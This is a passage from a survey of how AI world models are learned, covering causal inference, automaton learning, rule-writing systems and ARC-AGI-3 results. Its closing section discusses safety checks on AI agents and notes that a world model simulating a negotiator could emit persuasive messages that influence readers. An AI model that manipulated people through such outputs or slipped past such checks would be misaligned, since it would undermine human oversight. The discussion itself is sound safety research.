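The strongest argument for predicting pixels or tokens is that the data fix the target, so a network cannot make it easier by discarding information. Balestriero and LeCun agree that reconstruction prevents collapse. People can also compare the network's predictions directly with what happened. Supporters of predicting representations answer that much of the information in pixels or tokens is useless and takes a lot of compute to generate. According to *From Generation to Simulation*, V-JEPA 2-AC needs about 16 seconds to plan each action, while a planner that generates pixels needs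 about four minutes under similar conditions.

Direct comparisons of training objectives are rarely fair. Terver and colleagues cite an experiment in which DINO-WM outperformed DreamerV3 at reaching goals without reward labels, but DreamerV3 normally relies on rewards. A cleaner test changes only the objective. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) compares DreamerV3 with two versions that keep its recurrent dynamics but drop the decoder. NE-Dreamer, introduced in *Next Embedding Prediction Makes World Models Stronger* (2026), predicts the next frame's representation, while R2-Dreamer matches its state to the current frame's representation. Without a decoder, both need an extra term to prevent collapse. *Dreamer-CDP* (2026) is another attempt to replace reconstruction with predicted representations.

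The two approaches also work together. Dreamer 4's dynamics model predicts compressed representations, so it differs from a JEPA mainly in that its encoder was trained by reconstruction. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) compared encoders that reconstructed images equally well. Those that had also learned to predict future representations led to better video models on most measures than those that had learned to predict future pixels, especially when the generator used few denoising steps. This is good evidence for training representations to be predictable, but not for dropping reconstruction, because every encoder was also trained to reconstruct.

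Whether a model can safely discard a detail depends on what people will ask of it. Maes and colleagues changed videos partway through and measured the error in LeWorldModel's predictions. The error rose sharply when an object jumped to a new position, but the rise was not statistically significant when an object changed colour. Ignoring colour is sensible for pushing a block, but a household robot may need to recognise colour to fetch a red cup.

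## What can be learned by watching, and what does acting add?

An observer watching an agent that only moves right will never find out what moving left does. The corridor has six combinations of cell and action, and a recording of this agent contains at most three of them. The recording, however long, fits both a model in which "left" moves the agent back one cell and a model in which "left" does nothing.

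A recording can mislead an observer even if it contains both moves. Suppose the motor for moving right fails when the battery is flat, and the agent moves right only when a light shows that the battery is charged. If the light is outside the camera's view, the observer sees a motor that never fails. An observer who then takes over the controls, still unable to see the light, will find that it sometimes fails. Statisticians call the battery's charge a *confounder*, a hidden influence on both the action and its result. An agent that learns from its own moves avoids this problem if it chooses them at random or using only its own observations. Among moments when those observations are the same, its choice is unrelated to the battery's charge, so the motor works as often as it would if somebody else imposed the move.

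### Seeing, doing and imagining

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) illustrates them with an imaginary drug.

- *Association* is what seeing one thing tells us about another, written $P(Y \mid X)$. Of the patients who took the drug, 74% survived, compared with 32% of the others.
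- *Intervention* is what happens when somebody sets a variable from outside, written $P(Y \mid do(X))$. If officials gave everyone the drug, 25% would survive, and if they gave it to nobody, 40% would.
- *Counterfactuals* concern what would have happened otherwise. Of the patients who went without the drug and died, about 2% would have lived if they had taken it.

The drug saves patients with a natural resistance to the disease and kills the rest. Doctors mostly prescribe it for a symptom that only resistant patients have, so it looks good in the records. An experiment would reveal the harm, but no experiment could measure the 2% directly, because nobody can go back and treat a patient who has died.

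Bareinboim and colleagues calculate all these numbers from a *structural causal model*. The model consists of hidden background variables with a probability distribution, and a function for each observed variable that computes its value from other variables. An intervention replaces one of these functions with a constant and leaves the others unchanged.

Observations cannot settle which way a cause runs. Suppose snapshots of a machine show a pump and a warning light both on 40% of the time, both off 40% of the time, and each on alone 10% of the time. The snapshots would look the same if the pump controlled the light, which followed it 80% of the time, if the light's circuit controlled the pump in the same way, or if both followed a hidden thermostat, each about 89% of the time.

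| Mechanism | Light on, when the pump happens to be on | Light on, after someone turns on the pump | Pump on, after someone turns on the light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pump controls light | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Light controls pump | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Thermostat controls both | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A few dozen experiments on each switch would distinguish the three rows, whereas a million more snapshots would not. Video would help a little, because a light that comes on after the pump can't have started the pump. But video wouldn't show that the pump turned on the light, since the thermostat might start the pump at once and the light a second later.

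The *causal hierarchy theorem* generalises the example. For any structural causal model, there is another that makes the same predictions about everything an observer could see but a different prediction about some intervention. This is true even when the variables look unrelated. In one of Bareinboim and colleagues' examples, half of the patients who receive a treatment recover, and so do half of those who don't. The treatment would cure another quarter of all patients, but none of them receive it, so treating everyone would raise the recovery rate to three quarters.

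In almost all models, experiments likewise leave some counterfactuals undetermined. "Almost all" here means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has probability zero of being an exception. If one variable always copies another exactly, for example, experiments do settle the counterfactuals.

Bareinboim and colleagues warn against reading the theorem as a general impossibility result. Someone who knew which patients were resistant could compare treated and untreated patients within each group and work out the drug's effect without an experiment. The theorem implies only that such knowledge has to come from outside the observed probabilities. This is a serious restriction for a world model, because an agent that adapts well to a large enough set of changes must have learned an approximate causal model.

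### The cost of learning from examples

Even when recordings contain enough information to determine the right model, finding it can take too long. One example is learning a deterministic finite automaton whose states each output "yes" or "no". A passive learner receives strings of symbols it did not choose, each with the automaton's final answer, and has to predict the answers for new strings from the same source.

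Kearns and Valiant (1994), in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata*, studied whether an algorithm could always learn finite automata from examples in polynomial time (time bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size). They proved that such an algorithm could also break RSA encryption, factor a family of large numbers and solve another problem used in cryptography. If any of these tasks is intractable, so is learning automata from examples. This holds even if the learner only has to do slightly better than guessing, and whatever form its model takes.

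The proof treats an eavesdropper as a learner. In public-key cryptography, anyone can encrypt messages of their own choosing, so an eavesdropper can collect as many examples of correct decoding as they like, each a coded message paired with its plain version. A compact decoding rule must exist, because the intended recipient has one. If the eavesdropper could learn that rule efficiently from the examples, the code would not be secure. Kearns and Valiant looked for the simplest machines that were still hard to learn in this way, and found that even small automata were.

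The theorem concerns the worst case, so it rules out only a method guaranteed to work for every automaton and every source of examples. It does not show that a particular street map or kitchen is hard to learn by watching. Efficient algorithms can learn typical automata, whose states have randomly assigned outputs, from random inputs that the algorithms did not choose.

### Learning by asking

Dana Angluin's algorithm L\* gets around this obstacle by asking two kinds of questions. In a *membership query*, the learner picks a string and finds out whether the automaton accepts it. In an *equivalence query*, the learner proposes a complete automaton, and a teacher either accepts it or supplies a string on which it is wrong. The University of Oxford's *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries* describes a version that keeps a list of *access words*, which each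 lead to a different state, and a list of *test words*, which tell the states apart.

1. The learner extends each access word by each possible action and tries every test word from there. If the results match those of no existing access word, it has found a new state and adds the extended word to the list.
2. When no new states turn up, the learner builds an automaton with one state for each access word and proposes it to the teacher.
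3. If the teacher supplies a counterexample, the learner uses a binary search to find the step at which its automaton went wrong. This yields a new access word and a new test word, and the learner returns to the first step.

Suppose the agent in the corridor starts each query in cell 1, chooses a sequence of moves, and gets the final reading as the answer. It reads "wall" if it stays put or moves left, but "open" if it moves right, so "right" becomes an access word. From there, either move gives "wall". The learner sees no sign of a third state, so it proposes a world with only two, "end" and "middle". The teacher replies with "right, right, right", which gives "wall" in the corridor but "open" in the proposed world. The learner discovers that it had mistaken the cell after "right, right" for the starting cell, so it adds "right, right" as an access word and "right" as a test.

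| Access word | Reading | Reading after another move right |
|---|---|---|
| (no moves) | wall | open |
| right | open | wall |
| right, right | wall | wall |

Any further move from these cells leads to one of the same three rows, so the next proposal is the three-cell corridor. The final column has the same function as a test in a predictive state representation.

With $m$ states, $k$ actions and counterexamples of at most $n$ moves, the learner needs at most $m$ equivalence queries and about $m^2(1+k)+m\log_2 n$ membership queries. For 1,000 states, ten actions and counterexamples of up to 1,000 moves, that is about 11 million membership queries, which is a lot for a robot but easy for a program exploring a simulation.

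The teacher matters as much as the experiments. Easwaran (2005) notes in *Inferring Automata and its Application to Compositional Verification* that experimenting alone is also hard, because some states are hard to reach. For example, a lock with two buttons may open only after one particular sequence of 20 presses. Until the learner tries that sequence, out of about a million possibilities, the lock behaves exactly like one that never opens. If the learner concludes that it never opens, a teacher can provide the sequence as a counterexample.

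Experiments also help less when the world has several interacting parts. *When Won't Membership Queries Help?* shows that, under similar cryptographic assumptions, no polynomial-time algorithm can learn to predict intersections of automata, even if it can test inputs of its choice (membership queries). An example is a light that comes on only when several machines are all in the right state.

### One unbroken stream

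L\* returns to the same starting state before every query, which an agent in the real world usually can't do. *Inference of Finite Automata Using Homing Sequences* (Rivest and Schapire, 1989) removed the need for a reset by using a *homing sequence*, a fixed series of actions whose readings show which state the agent ends up in. In the corridor, a single move right is enough. The readings before and after it are "wall, open" if the agent ends in cell 2, and "open, wall" or "wall, wall" if it ends in cell 3. Every finite automaton has a homing sequence, though it may be long.

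The learner runs a separate copy of L\* for each series of readings that the homing sequence can produce. After "wall, open", the copy that treats cell 2 as its starting point makes its next query. The learner then runs the homing sequence again, and the copy that matches the new readings makes the next query. With $m$ states there are at most $m$ copies, so one of them must finish within about $m$ times as many queries as L\* needs with a reset.

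The learner starts with a guess at the homing sequence, which can even be the empty sequence. If the same readings followed by the same test ever give two different results, the guessed sequence does not distinguish two states, and the learner lengthens it.

Rivest and Schapire also found a way to deal with some worlds that have too many states to list. For example, an agent might face a ring of 20 lamps and see only the one in front. It can turn the ring or flip the lamp it sees. There are $2^{20}$ states, over a million. A test is a sequence of actions, and its result is the final reading. Every test is equivalent to checking whether a particular lamp is on or whether it is off, so there are only 40 classes of equivalent tests. Easwaran describes a version of the algorithm that works with these classes instead of states. The number of classes can be as low as the logarithm of the number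 of states, but in some worlds it is exponentially larger than the number of states.

Every action in the ring can be undone. Rivest and Schapire call automata with this property *permutation automata*, and their method learns them without a teacher. The corridor is not a permutation automaton, because moving right leads to cell 3 from both cell 2 and cell 3. For other automata, a long random walk can replace the teacher. *Exactly Learning Automata of Small Cover Time* shows that this works as long as the walk passes through every state. From cell 1 of the corridor, random moves reach cell 3 after six moves on average. If a wrong press sends the lock back to the beginning, random pressing takes about 2.1 million presses to open it.

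Without a reset, as Easwaran points out, these guarantees apply to a single stream of experience only if the agent can reach every state from every other. A robot that drops and breaks a vase can't return to the state in which the vase was whole, so it can run that experiment only once. The methods described here also assume that the same action in the same state always has the same result.

### Actions that separate one variable from another

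Actions can also help a model separate latent variables. Klindt and colleagues proved a guarantee for LeJEPA, which doesn't use actions, but it leaves the variables mixed by an unknown rotation. In September 2026, *I Act Therefore I Am* gave conditions under which an action-conditioned JEPA recovers each variable separately. Each coordinate of its representation is then an invertible function of exactly one true variable, though the coordinates may come in any order.

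The theorem assumes $d$ variables. Each one's next value depends on some of the present values, the action and noise of its own. Training minimises

$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\ln p(z_t \mid z_{t-1}, a_{t-1})\big]-\lambda H(z_t),$$

where $z_t$ is the representation, $a_{t-1}$ the action and $H$ the entropy. The first term rewards good predictions, and the second prevents the network from discarding information to make prediction easier.

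Two conditions matter most. First, the observation must determine the state, which already excludes the corridor. Second, for $d$ variables, there must be $2d+1$ actions that change the dynamics in sufficiently different ways. The log probability of each variable's next value has a slope and a curvature, which gives $2d$ numbers for each action. Compared with a baseline action, the other $2d$ actions must change these numbers in linearly independent ways. With five variables, that takes 11 actions.

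If the next value is Gaussian with mean $f$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the condition requires the available actions to change both the mean and the variance. The slope at $s$ is $-(s-f)/\sigma^2$ and the curvature is $-1/\sigma^2$. Actions that only shift the means fail because they leave every curvature unchanged, and actions that only change the noise fail because they change the slope and the curvature in a fixed proportion. Pushing a cup harder might change both where it goes and how predictably it gets there, but the theorem would not cover a robot whose movements are equally noisy whatever it does.

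In simulations, the average rank correlation between the learned coordinates and the true variables rose from 0.86 with five action settings to 0.96 with fifty. It fell from 0.96 to 0.53 as the researchers hid more and more of the observation. Recovery was also worse when actions changed only the means or only the noise, as the theory predicts. The method did better than two other JEPAs in four visual environments. In one of these, a nonlinear decoder could recover the state almost completely from another JEPA's representation ($R^2$ of 0.989), but the representation's coordinates had an average correlation of only 0.49 with the individual variables.

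The network doesn't have to choose the actions itself. The theorem treats them as recorded inputs, so a log of someone else's actions will do if it is varied enough. How that person behaved matters a great deal, as it did for the simulated robot arm. The theorem also assumes that the noise is independent of the action, which excludes cases like the unseen battery. Without that assumption, the network could learn that moving right always works.

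### Choosing what to try

An agent that can choose its actions should prefer those that will teach it most. Let $\theta$ stand for whatever the agent doesn't know about the rules. After history $h$, the *expected information gain* of an action or sequence of actions $a$ is

$$H(o \mid h,a)-\mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[H(o \mid h,a,\theta)\big],$$

where $o$ is the resulting observation and the average is over the agent's present beliefs about $\theta$. The first term measures how uncertain the agent is about the result. The second is the part of that uncertainty that would remain even if it knew the rules.

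In the earlier example, an agent is at the left end of a corridor that is equally likely to have three cells or four. It can find out which by moving right twice, so the expected information gain is 1 bit. Watching a door that opens and closes at random has an expected gain of zero, but an agent that only sought surprises might watch it forever.

The same example shows why an agent has to plan its experiments. A single move from the left end can't tell the agent which corridor it is in, because the result is the same in both. An agent that looks only one step ahead would therefore have no reason to set off. An agent with a plan settles the question in two moves, while random moves take six on average. If the uncertainty were about the hundredth cell, a plan would take 99 moves and random moves would take 9,900 on average. These figures are derived from the corridor's rules and leave out the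 computation a real agent would need. Planning helps little with the lock, because each wrong code eliminates only one possibility.

In the AutumnBench experiments of Warrier and colleagues, people scored better than the models, and the way they explored may be part of the reason. People used the reset button at least once in every one of the 43 worlds, while Claude 4 Sonnet never used it in 31 of them. People's actions also became more predictable towards the end of exploration than the models' did, as one would expect if people were testing particular ideas. Warrier and colleagues acknowledge that showing that resets caused people's better scores would take an experiment that changes how participants explore.

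### Learning from other people's experiments

Passive data can contain interventions. Someone who only reads the report of a drug trial still learns what happened when doctors assigned a treatment. Similarly, the taxi network trained on random walks chose none of the turns in its training data, but it learned a far better map than the networks trained only on efficient routes.

In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) asked whether a model could also learn from recordings how to experiment. Their artificial worlds had five variables, A to E, with new causal links in every episode. An expert set each variable in turn to see what changed, then chose the intervention that would make a given variable as large as possible. The researchers trained a transformer only to imitate the expert's recorded actions.

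D never affected E in the training data, even indirectly, but in the test D was the main influence on E and the agent could choose its own actions. The agent experimented, discovered that D affected E, and obtained close to the best possible reward. Simple rules, such as repeating whichever action had produced the highest value or relying on correlations, matched the expert's choices less closely than the agent did. In a version with ten variables, a cue marked five as relevant, and the agent learned to experiment only on those five, even when it had never seen that combination of relevant variables.

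Language can supply some of the information that observations lack. In another task, the rewarded object in the training data was always unique in shape, colour and texture at once, so agents could not tell from rewards alone which property mattered. Agents that also learned to predict explanations mentioning only shape later chose by shape when a different object was unique in each property. Lampinen and colleagues then gave Chinchilla, a language model trained only to predict text, four examples of experiments in which one of two properties mattered. The model could work out that the third property mattered in a new case, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning.

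These results refute the claim that a system trained on passive data can only learn associations. They do not conflict with the causal hierarchy theorem, because the agent learned from the recordings how to investigate a new world, but obtained the facts about each one from its own interventions. In a follow-up test, agents that could only observe the new worlds failed.

The recordings were also unusually easy to learn from, because the expert's experiments were thorough and the learner could see everything on which the expert based its decisions. Recordings of the agent in the corridor with the battery light would be harder to learn from, since an imitator that can't see the light can't tell when to move right. Lampinen and colleagues cite earlier work by Ortega and colleagues showing that imitation can fail for this reason. Lampinen and colleagues used small causal worlds without feedback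 loops, and they expect agents that also learn by acting to develop more robust strategies. The low AutumnBench scores of language models also suggest that learning by acting would help, since the models' training data presumably described a great many experiments.

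## Can a world model be learned as readable rules or code?

Angluin's algorithm L\* produces a readable world model, a table of states and the moves between them. But the table needs a row for every state, so a corridor of a million cells would need a million rows. A single rule with variables can cover every move to the right: if the agent moves right from cell X, and cell Y is immediately to the right of X, the agent will be in Y at the next step. If the model also assumes that facts stay true until something incompatible replaces them, it needs no separate rule for walls. The rightmost cell has no cell to its right, so the rule doesn't apply there and the agent stays where it is.

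### The Apperception Engine

The Apperception Engine searches for rules of this kind. *Making sense of sensory input* (Evans, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2019) describes its input as a sequence of sensor readings, which may have gaps, already sorted by another process into categories such as "on" and "off". The engine outputs a theory with four parts: a list of objects and their possible properties, starting facts, rules, and constraints on which facts can be true together. Static rules infer further facts about the same moment, and causal rules infer facts about the next one. Running the theory forward must reproduce every reading.

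The theory must also meet four unity conditions:

- *Spatial unity*: at every moment, a chain of relations, such as "is next to", connects any two objects.
- *Conceptual unity*: every property and relation appears in some constraint, for example that a sensor is either on or off but not both.
- *Static unity*: the facts at any one moment satisfy all the constraints and static rules.
- *Temporal unity*: causal rules connect each state to the next, and they apply to all objects at all times.

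One of the paper's examples has two sensors, a and b, with several readings missing.

| Time | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor a | ? | off | on | on | ? | on | on | off | on | ? |
| Sensor b | ? | on | off | on | on | off | on | on | ? | ? |

One theory adds a third sensor, c, that nobody can see. The three form a ring, and each takes on the reading that its left-hand neighbour had one step earlier:

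$$\text{left}(X,Y)\wedge\text{on}(X)\Rightarrow\text{on}(Y),\qquad \text{left}(X,Y)\wedge\text{off}(X)\Rightarrow\text{off}(Y).$$

If a and b start on and c starts off, the theory reproduces every reading and fills the gaps. Sensor a was off at time 5, b was off at time 9, and both will be on at time 10. The engine measures a theory's size by counting its starting facts and the terms in its rules. This theory has six starting facts (three readings and three neighbour relations) and two rules with three terms each, so its size is 12. A theory in which each sensor separately cycles through three hidden states has size 16, and one in which the sensors move along a row of black and white cells has size 17. The engine searches for the smallest theory, so it selects the ring.

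All three theories predict the same readings forever, so only an experiment could tell them apart. If someone switched sensor a off by hand, sensor b would turn off one step later if the sensors formed a ring, but would carry on as before if each had its own cycle. The engine can't run this experiment because its theories don't include actions. It therefore chooses the ring only because of how it scores theories. A theory that anyone can read may still describe a mechanism that doesn't exist.

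The unity conditions do not prevent memorisation either. Evans and colleagues prove that every sequence has a theory that meets these conditions, but the theory in their proof gives each object a new hidden state at every time step. Its only disadvantage under their method is its large size.

### Good scores on very small problems

*Evaluating the Apperception Engine* (Evans, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2020) tested the engine on 256 cellular automata, 30 rhythms and tunes, and 30 letter sequences from intelligence tests. The automata were rings of 11 cells that switch on and off depending on their neighbours. A prediction counted as correct only if it was right for every sensor.

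| Method | Automata | Rhythms and tunes | Letter sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apperception Engine | 97.3% | 73.3% | 76.7% |
| Repeat the last reading | 29.2% | 0.0% | 33.3% |
| Simple neural network | 15.5% | 1.3% | 17.9% |
| LSTM | 3.3% | 0.0% | 18.7% |

The engine's input did not specify which cells were neighbours, so the engine had to construct that relation. For one automaton, it reduced a table of eight cases to two rules: a cell switches on if its right-hand neighbour is on, and switches off if it and both neighbours are on. It also solved 18 of 20 tasks in which moving objects hid one another.

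These comparisons are weak evidence about neural networks in general. Each network learned from a single sequence, typically of fewer than 300 bits, and on the automata and letters both networks did worse than repeating the last reading. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the lack of data explains these results, but argue that the test was fair because the engine also saw only one sequence. But they also gave the engine the order of the alphabet and of the musical notes, and an initial list of object types and properties for each kind of task.

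The evidence that unity helps is also mixed. Removing conceptual unity lowered accuracy on the automata to 5.3%, but this is partly because of how the engine handles time. A fact persists until an incompatible one replaces it, so if no facts are incompatible, everything that was ever true stays true. Removing spatial unity lowered accuracy only from 97.3% to 95.7% on the automata and not at all on rhythms and tunes.

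Scale is a bigger problem. The theory for "Three Blind Mice" needed 10 rules and 34 starting facts, and the engine ran out of time or memory on eight of the 30 rhythms and tunes. To check a rule, the engine must consider every way of assigning objects to the rule's variables. With 11 objects and three variables, there are $11^3 = 1{,}331$ ways, but with 1,000 objects there are a billion.

The original engine also treats every reading as correct. Given 20 readings with a single error, it invented three hidden properties to count the steps until the error. A version that balances the complexity of a theory against the number of readings it gets wrong was still 88% accurate when 30% of the readings were wrong. But it needed sequences of about 30 readings to learn patterns that the original could learn from 10.

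A later extension accepts raw input by simulating a small neural network, whose weights can take only two values, inside the same logic program that represents the rules. A solver then finds the weights and the rules together, so the network learns categories that suit the rules. No one has to sort the readings beforehand, but the solver must now search over the weights too, and the search was already too large for many tunes.

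### Language models that write the rules

A language model can avoid much of this search by proposing likely programs. WorldCoder (Tang, Key and Ellis, 2024) uses a language model to write Python code for the transition function and the reward. The code must reproduce everything the agent has experienced, and any errors go back to the language model for repair. The code must also be optimistic, meaning that it predicts that some plan leads to a reward. If that plan fails in the real environment, the failure provides new evidence about the part of the model that the agent needs.

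A single program can be hard to repair, and WorldCoder's code has no way to represent chance. PoE-World, from Piriyakulkij and colleagues (2025), has a language model write many small programs, or experts, that each predict part of what happens next. It multiplies their predictions,

$$p(s'\mid h,a)\propto\prod_i p_i(s'\mid h,a)^{\theta_i},$$

where $h$ is the history and $\theta_i$ is a weight learned from data. Suppose the agent moves right in cell 3. An expert on movement gives "one cell further" a probability of 0.9 and "no change" 0.1, while an expert on walls gives them 0.01 and 0.99. With both weights at 1, "no change" gets 0.099/(0.009 + 0.099), or about 0.92. If the data lead PoE-World to raise the wall expert's weight to 2, this becomes 0.999. People can read each expert separately, but to know what the model will predict they also have to know how the experts' weights compare.

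Both systems receive a description of the objects in a scene. Courtis, Li and Sanner (2026), in *OPINE-World*, had their system work out the objects for itself, from the pictures in unfamiliar games. A language model keeps notes in English about possible rules and goals, and writes Python code for the rules it is ready to commit to. In one game, clicking a cell changes its colour to the next in a fixed order and may change nearby cells too. The rule for a cell $c$ is

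$$\text{colour}'(c)=\begin{cases}\text{next}(\text{colour}(c)) & \text{if a click hits or affects } c,\\ \text{colour}(c) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

OPINE-World also records what each action has done to each type of object. Suppose the agent in the corridor has tried moving right eight times, and it moved six times and stayed put twice. In a deterministic world, mixed results mean that the description is missing something. If OPINE-World divides the cases by whether there is a wall on the right, each group has only one result. It then gives each group a priority for further testing,

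$$1-\frac{\text{count of the most common result}}{1+\text{number of observations}},$$

which is 0.14 for the six open cases and 0.33 for the two at the wall. The agent should therefore test the wall again first.

Without this record, OPINE-World running on Claude Opus 4.8 completed 12 of 25 games instead of 20. In the nine games where performance differed, the full system found 920 effects and the reduced one found 449. Both wrote code that explained almost everything they had found (99.9% and 96.4%), so the reduced system failed mainly because it hadn't run the right experiments.

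Courtis and colleagues also compared OPINE-World with WorldCoder on simpler puzzles, using the same language model, GPT-6 Luna. OPINE-World mastered all six tasks with keys and doors, while WorldCoder mastered four and failed the other two because its planner reached the 24-hour limit. Even with an accurate program, an agent can fail if it takes too long to find a plan.

### ARC-AGI-3

The 25 games belong to ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from ARC Prize that gives no instructions to players, who have to find out what the objects do and what the goal is. The score depends on how many levels a player completes and how few actions this takes compared with people. In spring 2026, leading models could hardly play. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% and 0.18% on a private set of games.

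OPINE-World, a system that makes a model write and test explicit rules, raised GPT-5.5's score to 84.3% and Opus 4.8's to 78.4% on the public games. Courtis and colleagues compare these scores with 0.5% and 1.5% for the models alone, which exaggerates the improvement because the lower scores come from harder games. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* reports 4.9% for Opus 4.8 alone on the public games, which still leaves a gain of 73.5 percentage points.

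By September, the best model no longer needed such a system. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for two setups. In the standard one, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. In the other, OpenAI's software kept the model's hidden reasoning between actions and compressed long conversations instead of dropping them.

| Reasoning effort | Own notes only | Reasoning preserved |
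|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels when its reasoning was preserved and its effort was set to maximum. The median comes from tests with about 500 members of the public and includes only those who completed the level.

Other models soon caught up. ARC Prize's *Results* page, which had entries up to 20 November 2026, lists GPT-6.2 at 100.00%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. It also lists GPT-6 at 99.95%, far above anything Astra achieved with notes alone, so the top scores probably come from setups that preserve more than notes.

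The choice of setup also affects how fast progress seems. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the lower figure is from the standard setup, where Astra scored 62.7%. That setup had discarded Sol's reasoning after each action, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* explains that ARC Prize chose a simple setup to make models' weaknesses visible and comparisons fair. In the standard setup, scores still rose eightfold between July and September.

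### How much of the model is in the notes?

Astra's notes looked like a readable world model, written in a shorthand that Astra developed for the positions of objects, the rules and its plans. One note, "P=(24,20), empty, facing west", gives the player's position, what it is carrying and its direction. Another lists which parts of a mechanism to lengthen or shorten, and in what order.

Much of the gap between 62.7% and 99.9% probably comes from remembering earlier moves and their results, rather than from a part of Astra's world model that cannot be written down. With no reasoning effort, there should be little hidden reasoning to preserve, yet the score still rose from 35.2% to 96.7%. Astra could have written down the earlier moves and results if it had predicted that they would matter. ARC Prize couldn't see the preserved reasoning, but someone who could see it might understand it.

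The 62.7% result also doesn't show that the notes were a complete model of the games Astra solved. Astra could reason afresh before each action and draw on what it had learned in training about keys, mazes and puzzles. The notes might be useless to a reader without that background. ARC Prize could test this by giving them to a person or a different model and asking for a prediction of the next frame.

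Code is easier to test, because anyone can run it without Astra. In a third setup, called PRO-LONG, Astra could write and run programs. For a maze game, it began with a program for finding routes. It later added one for fights, one for moving patrols and one that compared its predictions with what happened. Engineers could check these programs against the game, but they would still have to show that Astra's choices depended on them. A network that can score almost 100% without writing any code might keep an accurate program without using it to choose its actions.

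High scores also give developers less reason to make models readable. GPT-5.5 could barely play, so developers who wanted it to win had good reason to make it write down the rules. Developers using GPT-6.2 don't need to do this to win, so they would have to value readable rules for their own sake.

The games are also unusually well suited to readable rules. ARC Prize stresses that they are deterministic, with closed-ended mechanics and goals. OPINE-World relies on this determinism when it treats mixed results as a sign of a missing distinction. If the agent's motors failed at random one time in ten, the results would stay mixed however finely it divided the cases, and it could keep looking for a cause that doesn't exist. The code would also fail OPINE-World's test that it reproduce every past observation, unless it memorised each failure. Even in the games, as Courtis and colleagues note,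 passing that test doesn't guarantee correct predictions about objects the agent has never encountered.

### Explicit models for safety

Some researchers want explicit world models so that people can check what an AI system will do before they let it act. In 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues set out an approach they call *guaranteed safe AI*. It needs a world model, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that proves that the system meets the specification according to the model. Suppose the specification forbids the agent in the corridor from entering cell 3. If the model assumes reliable motors, a controller that moves right from cell 1 and left from cell 2 is safe, and the proof has only two cases. But if the real motors go the wrong way one time in ten, the agent will enter cell 3 on a tenth of its moves from cell 2, even though the proof is correct for the model. The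 world model therefore has to represent what its designers don't know.

In 2025, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed *Scientist AI*, a system designed around this uncertainty, with no goals of its own. One part would generate theories to explain the data, and another would answer questions by weighing the theories' predictions. It could check AI agents by estimating the probability that a proposed action would cause harm. Suppose the risk is 0.1% under a theory with probability 0.9, but 50% under a rival with probability 0.1. The overall risk is about 5%, so a check with a limit of 1% would block the action even though it is safe according to the leading theory. The Apperception Engine would keep only the leading theory. Evans and colleagues considered keeping several, but this required too much computation even for their small problems.

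Thane Ruthenis's 2025 research agenda aims to build a world model without an agent attached. Training would force the model to organise what it learns into a hierarchy of human-readable concepts. Unlike the language models that write Python for OPINE-World, it would keep all its knowledge in readable form. Nobody has built such a model, and the agenda is mostly a plan for finding the theory it would need.

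All three proposals have to work at a scale far beyond any game. If a nursery tune takes 44 rules and facts, no person could read a complete program for a city. People might need to read only the part relevant to a question, if they could find it and a machine could verify the rest, but this depends on the program dividing into parts. When Courtis and colleagues required the rules to be organised by type of object, predictions became less accurate, because many effects involved several types at once. The same problem will probably arise in a city, since it arose in a game with only a handful of object types.

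The concepts may also be unfamiliar. The Apperception Engine gives the properties it invents names like $p_1$, and a person has to work out that, in a tune, $p_1$ means someone is pressing the note. Language models choose more helpful names, but a variable called "guard" might not track exactly the things a person would call guards. A specification that forbids harm is even more vulnerable to this mismatch, because the proof covers only what the program counts as harm. Natural latents offer some hope that the program's concepts will match a person's, but no guarantee for a concept like harm.

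Modelling other agents raises a different difficulty. To predict a skilled negotiator, a world model has to work out what the negotiator would say, so its output may contain the persuasive message itself. That message could influence whoever reads the prediction, even though the world model has no goals. Explicit code would help engineers find where a program simulates an agent and limit that part's output, but it would not necessarily help them foresee what the simulated agent will do. For example, "the opponent plays the best available move" is a readable rule, but engineers can't work out which chess move is best just by reading it.
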